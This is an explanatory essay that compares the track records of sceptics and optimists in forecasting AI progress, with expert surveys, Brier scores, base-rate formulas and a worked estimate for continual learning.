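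The roboticist Rodney Brooks is one of the few sceptics to have left a record that anyone can check. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews dated predictions that he first made eight years earlier about driverless cars, robots, AI and space travel. He did not expect to live to see the Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes with most of the air pumped out, and he marked that prediction as settled when the last of the Hyperloop companies went out of business. He has 19 predictions left, none of them due before 2030.

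Including forgotten doubts would raise the share of obstacles that fell slowly or still stand, but it's hard to say by how much because nobody has a list of them. A better test uses forecasts that researchers collected before anyone knew the outcomes.

### Ten milestones out of 32

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts by the researcher Katja Grace and her colleagues. Besides human-level AI, the experts considered 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school essay and winning the World Series of Poker. For each task, they estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

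The research organisation Rethink Priorities graded these forecasts in February 2023. "Feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year if it chose to. The grader couldn't observe that directly, so he checked whether anyone had publicly done the task by 2023 and compared the result with the forecasts for 2022. The experts' probabilities implied that about nine milestones would be met, and he judged that ten had been.

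He also calculated a Brier score, which measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, so lower is better. The experts scored 0.21. The table compares this with what other forecasters would have scored on the same 32 tasks. The grader worked out three of the comparisons, and the rest follow from the formula.

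| Forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| The experts' actual forecasts | 0.21 |
| The same forecasts, with every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| The same forecasts, with every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| The experts' dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |
| 10% for every task | 0.26 |
| 0% for every task | 0.31 |
| 31% for every task | 0.21 |

So the experts did better than a sceptic who gave every task a 10% chance, and better than if they had been more hopeful or more doubtful. But as the last row shows, someone who knew only the overall proportion, 10 out of 32 (31%), and nothing about which tasks were easier, would have matched them. Nobody could have known that proportion in 2016, but the match suggests that the experts' success came mostly from judging the overall pace.

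The score is also only approximate. The grader rounded probabilities down when a date fell between two of the experts' answers, which probably made the experts look worse. He changed two verdicts after a reader objected, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Grace, in *Atari early*, had thought it more likely than not that AI could already beat professionals at Atari games, years before the median date of 2026, but Rethink Priorities counted that milestone as unmet.

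A second grading, in Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, had a similar result. The experts' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% range, because they had expected AI to have beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

The forecasts are now due for a full regrading, because 28 of the 32 median dates had passed by the summer of 2026. One of the other four was already far too late. In 2016 the experts' median date for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, but Erdős's unit distance conjecture was disproved in 2026. They had given such theorems a 10% chance within ten years, so they considered a result this early unlikely but possible.

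### The forecasts of 2022 and after

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions but mostly different experts. Nine milestones arrived before their median dates and none after. That comparison is unfair, because the earliest median date was 2024 and Alexander graded the answers before any milestone could be late. Still, the experts expected five of the milestones to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT met them three months after the survey. They also expected a program to win at poker in 2027, although one had beaten leading professionals in 2019.

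Alexander suspects that the experts were partly giving numbers that sounded reasonable. In six years, their typical date for a milestone had moved back by three years. Someone who always answers "about six years" will seem accurate only if asked about six years before the event. The wording of questions also affected the answers. In 2016, the experts' median estimate was 45 years for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years for the automation of all occupations.

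People with proven skill at forecasting did no better on AI. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters", who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to four results that AI later achieved.

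| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters gave the four results an average chance of less than 10%, and all four happened. A single event with a 2.3% chance does sometimes happen, but four unlikely results are harder to explain as luck.

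The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran earlier forecasting contests on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress in these contests, on benchmarks such as MATH, and the superforecasters did so by more. The AI experts adjusted by the second year, but the superforecasters kept making forecasts that were too low.

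Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it was $7.50. They expected machines to capture at least 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was about 10,000. Across all 38 questions settled so far, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Most things that might happen in a given two or three years don't, so a sceptic who doubted all of them would score fairly well.

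Forecasts about AI have remained too low since then. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a $1 million prize. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted in August and September 2025, the median expert forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. One doubter cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. He had said that June, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

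OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven problems on September 8, 2026, as Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026) describes. The solution shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down by producing infinite speeds. The obstacle the Clay president named had lasted 15 months.

Even so, the forecasters who gave a low figure for 2027 will probably be scored as correct, even if the mathematics surprises them. The question requires the Clay Institute to accept the solution, which under the institute's rules can't happen until at least two years after publication. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland tells Reynolds that he gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030.

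In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of 15 problems, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In spring 2026 the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours by May 8, before the survey was over, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

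Even a forecaster who expects fast progress can underestimate it. In January 2026 the blogger behind Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how the blogger gave up on that prediction within months, then found on closer inspection that the case was more ambiguous.

### The optimists' record

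Optimists about human-level AI have a longer record of failed predictions. Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that in 1978 machines would reach the level of a "baby Newton" and set off an explosion in science. By 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

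However, some of the best-known examples are unreliable. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he vehemently denied saying it. People repeat stories about foolish optimists as readily as stories about foolish sceptics, and with about as little checking.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI gives a fairer picture. In it, 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The dates chosen by the first two groups have now passed, so 59% of respondents were too optimistic, but a large minority wasn't, even at the height of the enthusiasm.

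Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates often differed by more than fifty years. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when it was made. About a third of the expert predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed.

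Human-level AI hadn't arrived, so the 15 predictions out of 95 that had come due had all failed, and the other 80 couldn't be judged yet. Until it arrives, the count can't include any optimists who were right or sceptics who were wrong.

One of the paper's best-known findings, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Sotala (2016) accepted the correction. The paper's collection of forecasts is also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of the individual forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

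Recent optimists have done better on narrow questions. A survey asked 421 people, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030, to forecast 2025 scores on five difficult AI benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score about 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
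| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Their guesses were too high once, too low twice, and almost exactly right the other two times. The widely read scenario *AI 2027*, which imagines superintelligence arriving within a few years, predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. It had a model scoring 85% on the software repairs by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario. The project estimated that overall progress that year was about 65% as fast as the scenario had imagined.

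The annual State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record and grades its own predictions. Of 69 predictions for the coming year, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. The report attributes the failures mostly to timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model. That didn't happen in time, but the figure soon looked modest. General forecasts about technology seem to do about as well, since Asimov and Clarke also got roughly half of theirs right, over much longer periods.

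### Who was further off

Since about 2021, doubters have been wrong more often about narrow AI tasks with clear answers, such as examinations, programming problems and proofs. The evidence for this is good, because several groups recorded their forecasts in advance and nearly all of them underestimated progress. It is weaker evidence about other periods, because the same few years of rapid progress surprised all these groups, and experts in 2016 had forecast the years before that about right.

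Optimists about human-level AI clearly erred more in forecasts made before 1980, most of which were for dates that have long since passed. Many forecasts made since 2010 are for dates still in the future, so it's too early to say which side will have erred more.

Optimists have also usually been too early about technologies that have to be built, sold and trusted. Fusion, hydrogen, carbon capture and driverless taxis are examples. I have only moderate confidence in this view, because flight is a famous exception and nobody has sampled such forecasts systematically.

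Revenue is an exception within AI. The 421 forecasters, who expected more from AI than almost anyone else, predicted that the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion.

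## From an unsolved obstacle to a probability

Suppose people have worked on an obstacle for T years without success, and we know nothing else about it. The simplest estimate of the chance that it falls within the next t years is:

t / (T + t)

An obstacle that has gone unsolved for 60 years has a 10/70 chance, or about 14%, of being solved in the next ten, and an even chance of lasting another 60.

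The estimate assumes that we are looking at the obstacle at a random point in the time it takes to solve. For it to be solved within ten years, more than six-sevenths of that time must already have passed, and the chance of that is one in seven.

Laplace's rule of succession gives nearly the same answer. It treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1), or 10/71 here. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* describes how people apply this to human-level AI, counting about 60 years of failure so far.

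Both versions assume that the obstacle will eventually be overcome and that every year of work counts the same. Unlike standing time, T also has to start when work on the problem began. LeCun named world models as an obstacle eight months ago, but researchers were working on them long before that, so setting T to 8 months gives an absurd 94% chance of success within ten years. In 1960, people had been working on machine translation for about nine years, so the formula would have given Bar-Hillel's obstacle an even chance of being overcome by 1969 and an 88% chance by 2023, the year it was overcome.

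Laplace's rule also gives the very first trial a 50% chance of success, which is far too generous for a hard problem. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts from a lower figure, q, for the first trial. The chance then becomes:

m / (n + m + 1/q − 1)

The obstacle that has gone unsolved for 60 years has a 6% chance of being solved in the next ten if q is 1 in 100, and a 3% chance if q is 1 in 300.

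### Counting effort instead of years

Years are a fair measure if about the same number of people work on the problem every year. If the field is growing, effort may be a better measure, such as researcher-years or computing power. The formula stays the same, with the total effort so far replacing T and the effort still to come replacing t.

Suppose total effort doubles every two years for ten years. It ends up 32 times as large as it is today, so 31 of the 32 parts are still to come, and the chance of success is 31/32, or about 97%. In general, if total effort doubles every d years, the chance of success within t years is:

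1 − 2^(−t/d)

T has dropped out, so it no longer matters how long the obstacle has stood.

| Growth of total effort | Chance of success within ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Doubles every 2 years | 97% |
| Doubles every 5 years | 75% |
| Doubles every 10 years | 50% |
| Doubles every 20 years | 29% |
| Same effort every year, 60 years so far | 14% |

A slowdown lowers the top figure only a little. If growth stops after four years and yearly effort then stays level, the chance is still 92%. If researchers get in each other's way, so that progress depends on only the square root of total effort, the chance is 82%.

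So the same obstacle can have a 14% or a 97% chance of being solved, depending on what the forecaster counts. In 1901, someone who thought people had been trying to fly for 4,000 years would have put the chance of success within two years at 0.05%. Someone who counted only the ten years of attempts with light engines would have put it at 17%. The second starting point was better, but the forecaster needed to know some engineering to choose it.

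Davidson tried measuring the effort to build human-level AI in calendar time, researcher-years and computing power. His central estimate in March 2021 was an 8% chance of success by 2036, and other assumptions he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. Researcher-years have since become harder to count, because AI now does some of the research. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, report that Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development. By "leads", Anthropic means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising.

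An effort clock can also mislead if it counts work that doesn't bear on the obstacle. Much of the money spent on chatbots, for example, does nothing to help a robot hold a wine glass. The formula would also give 97% for a problem that has no solution. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that no amount of this kind of effort will work has to lower the 97% to about 78%.

### How long conjectures last

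Mathematical conjectures are a useful check because they have clear starting dates and most people agree on when somebody has solved one. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal describes a list of conjectures that the research group AI Impacts took from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group estimated the share of conjectures still open at each age, using a method that also counts how long unsolved conjectures have been open so far.

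The result closely fits a curve with a half-life of 117 years. On such a curve, the hazard rate, meaning the chance per year that an open conjecture will be resolved, is about 0.6%, or 6% a decade, however long the conjecture has been open. The simple formula, by contrast, gives a conjecture that has been open for 60 years a 14% chance of being resolved within a decade, and one that has been open for 500 years a 2% chance.

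Bergal warns that the list contains only conjectures people remember. Especially hard conjectures may be better known, which would make the estimated half-life too long. Old conjectures that nobody solved may have been forgotten, which would make it too short.

The old rate may no longer hold. At the start of 2026, both the simple formula and the conjecture data gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.6% chance of being settled that year, and it was settled in November. One case proves little, since with 300 famous conjectures open, about two should be settled in an ordinary year. The range of problems that AI models can now solve is better evidence. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by April, AI models had solved more than half of the research problems in a test called First Proof, with varying amounts of human help. Much of the earlier work on Erdős's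 problems was less impressive. Scientific American describes most of it as improved literature search, though in at least two cases a model found an original proof with little human input.

More people are working on these problems too. Quanta Magazine (2026) profiles Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier. In 2024 he took six months off to do mathematics, partly because language models were becoming so capable, and he is now the fourth most prolific commenter on the main website for Erdős's problems. With this much new effort from people and machines, a rate measured over past centuries is probably much too low for the next ten years.

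### Several obstacles, and some that nobody has named

If a target has several prerequisites, it can't arrive before the last of them is met. Suppose there are three, each with a half-life of ten years, meaning a 50% chance of being met within ten years. If they are independent, the chance that all three are met within ten years is 0.5³, or 12.5%, and it reaches 50% after about 23 years.

But if a single method would remove all three, as GPT-4 probably removed both Bar-Hillel's obstacle and Marcus's, they count as one obstacle, and the chance is 50%. A forecaster who thinks the two situations are equally likely should average the two figures and say 31%.

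There may also be obstacles that nobody has named, or that few people mention, like the later steps in drug development when AlphaFold 2 appeared. Suppose the number of hidden obstacles is equally likely to be zero, one or two, and that they are also independent, with half-lives of ten years. This multiplies the chance of success by the average of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which is 0.58, so the 50% becomes 29% and the 12.5% becomes 7%.

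Shortcuts can be hidden too. If there is a 20% chance that someone reaches the target within ten years by a route that avoids all the obstacles, the 29% rises to 43% and the 7% to 26%. Forecasters who add hidden obstacles to their list but leave out hidden routes will make their estimates too low.

### When experts say "I don't see how"

When experts say a technology is decades away, they often mean they can't see how to build it. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that being unable to see how feels the same whether success is fifty years away or two. Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi both doubted they would succeed soon, although each led his field. People outside the leading team have even less evidence about the timing, because it depends on what the best-informed people know.

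He also thought that experts judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have now. He asked how old a neural network result had to be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was five years.

Yudkowsky expected no clear warning before human-level AI, because each sign would be open to dispute and people would wait to see how others reacted. He compared this to a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it.

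He accepted that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. Even a perfect forecaster can seem badly wrong just before success. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before the roll that shows it. If conjectures are resolved at a constant rate, mathematicians should expect an open one to stay open for another 169 years on average, even in the year before somebody proves it.

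But doubt is still weak evidence as long as it is even slightly more common when success is far away. Suppose that before asking an expert, we put the chance that a technology is near at 20%. Suppose also that an expert would voice doubt in 80% of cases where it is near and in 95% of cases where it is far. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that it is near, once the expert has voiced doubt:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.16 / 0.92 ≈ 17%

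The doubt lowers the estimate by less than three percentage points. If the expert instead said "I can see how to do it", the estimate would rise from 20% to 50%, because experts are four times as likely to say this when the technology is near (20%) as when it is not (5%).

Asking more experts helps only if they know different things. Ten doubters who had reached their views independently would lower the estimate to about 4%. If all ten had read the same papers, the estimate should stay close to 17%.

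A good measurement should change the estimate more than an opinion does. Suppose that some indicator, like the number k that Fermi's team tracked, improves in 70% of cases where success is near and in only 20% where it is far. A 20% estimate that success is near then rises to 47% if the indicator is improving and falls to about 9% if it isn't. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest where nobody has such an indicator, as with human-level AI.

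### Continual learning

The obstacle people raise most often in 2026 is probably continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning while it is in use. A language model's parameters normally stop changing when its training ends. The model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, or notes it has saved, but it doesn't build up skill over months as an employee does. Training it further on new material tends to overwrite what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

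Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked in 2023 why language models made no discoveries, doubts that AI will change the world very much without continual learning, the ability to learn on the job. In a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave his video editors as an example. Over many months, they learn what he and his audience like. A model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he has no way to help it improve.

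Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, and his former student Khurram Javed go further. They have founded a company to build agents that never stop learning, because they argue that the world is too complicated for any agent to learn in advance. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts language models at about a quarter of intelligence, but calls forgetting "totally curable". According to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026), a transcript attributed to Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, also describes continual learning as central to the company's research, though DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the transcript.

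Amodei thinks AI companies may be able to do without continual learning. He told Patel that broad training, together with what a model learns from the text in front of it, "may just be enough" for AI at the level of a country full of geniuses. A model can take in a million words at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. Programmers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read all the company's code before it starts. Patel replied that programming is unusual, because the code is a written record of nearly everything a newcomer has to learn. Amodei also saw a good chance that researchers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

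Amodei and Patel both have a point. For jobs that leave a full written record, a long memory may be able to replace learning. At 30,000 words a day, a million words is about a month of work, so a model would need a memory several times longer to match an editor's six months. Amodei regards that as an engineering problem, though Patel noted that people find models get worse at using very long texts.

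### What changed during 2026

In July 2026, the evidence favoured Patel. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested leading models on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game that was unlikely to have appeared in their training data. The models played the same opening section up to 30 times and could keep notes, but their scores stayed flat, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert human achieved. They repeated the same tactical mistakes and tried few of the possible decks. Even a guide from an experienced player raised their scores by only two to three and a half objectives.

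By October, leading models were improving with practice, whereas in July the gain had been zero or negative. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares models that had ten playthroughs with models that had only two, and reports that the extra practice gained Claude Opus 5.5 five objectives in one setting and other leading models two or three. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, like the best human player, exploited one powerful card, and it did so well that Epoch AI banned the card. Even without the card, Astra's average score was higher than the median person's.

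On this test, the obstacle lasted about three months. But the models improved by taking better notes, without any change to their parameters. An outside audit in July had also concluded that the test's set-up held the models back, so they may already have had some of the ability they seemed to lack.

Another test shows how much a model's score can depend on what the software around it lets it remember. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts models in unfamiliar games whose rules they have to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

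Progress also looks fast. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which lets agents work on long, realistic tasks with feedback, found that their learning speed was doubling roughly every three months. But these results still fall short of an editor who improves over half a year. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

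### Putting a number on it

Here too, the simple formula's result depends on the starting date. Counting from 1989, when researchers described catastrophic forgetting, it gives a 5% chance of a solution within the next two years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when the problem began to matter commercially, it gives 33%. If total effort is doubling every two years, the chance is 50%. The indicators improved quickly during 2026, which supports the higher figures, so Amodei's "good chance" seems reasonable.

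To see what this means for human-level AI, take a forecast for the end of 2031 with some made-up but plausible numbers:

- a solution to continual learning by then: 80%
- human-level AI by then, if there is a solution: 50%
- human-level AI being possible without a solution: 40%
- human-level AI by then, if it is possible without a solution and there is none: 30%.

The total is:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.424

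The forecast is about 42%. If somebody solved continual learning tomorrow, the forecast would rise to 50% or slightly more, so the problem being unsolved today lowers it by only about eight percentage points. If continual learning were still unsolved at the end of 2031, the chance that human-level AI had arrived by then would be just 12%. An obstacle that people expect to be solved soon is weak evidence about when a technology will arrive, but it becomes strong evidence if it remains unsolved.

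A sceptic could reasonably use different inputs. Someone who gives continual learning a 30% chance of being solved by 2031, and thinks human-level AI is impossible without it, gets a 15% chance of human-level AI by then. Most of the disagreement is then about how soon continual learning will be solved, which tests like Epoch AI's can help to settle.

### Slower clocks

Amodei also told Patel that deployment was held back partly by AI's difficulty in using a computer reliably. He recalled scores on one test of this skill rising from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter. Open-ended research has proved harder. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and tasks where it can't. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the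 papers. This is a serious obstacle to AI that automates its own research, but the result could soon be out of date, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

Their main argument is instead about how fast AI will transform society. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will set the pace. They count clinical trials of new drugs among the delays, but don't treat the length of a trial as fixed and want to know how far regulators could safely shorten it.

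Amodei partly agrees. He told Patel that large companies adopt AI more slowly than start-ups because they need approval from lawyers, security staff and managers. He had a hunch that AI at the level of a country of geniuses was a year or two away, but said large revenues might take up to five years more.

Slow organisations hardly matter to a forecast of what AI will be able to do, but they have to change before AI can have its full effect on the economy. A forecast of that effect should therefore measure progress in calendar time, not in effort. A trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years, even if computing power doubles every year.
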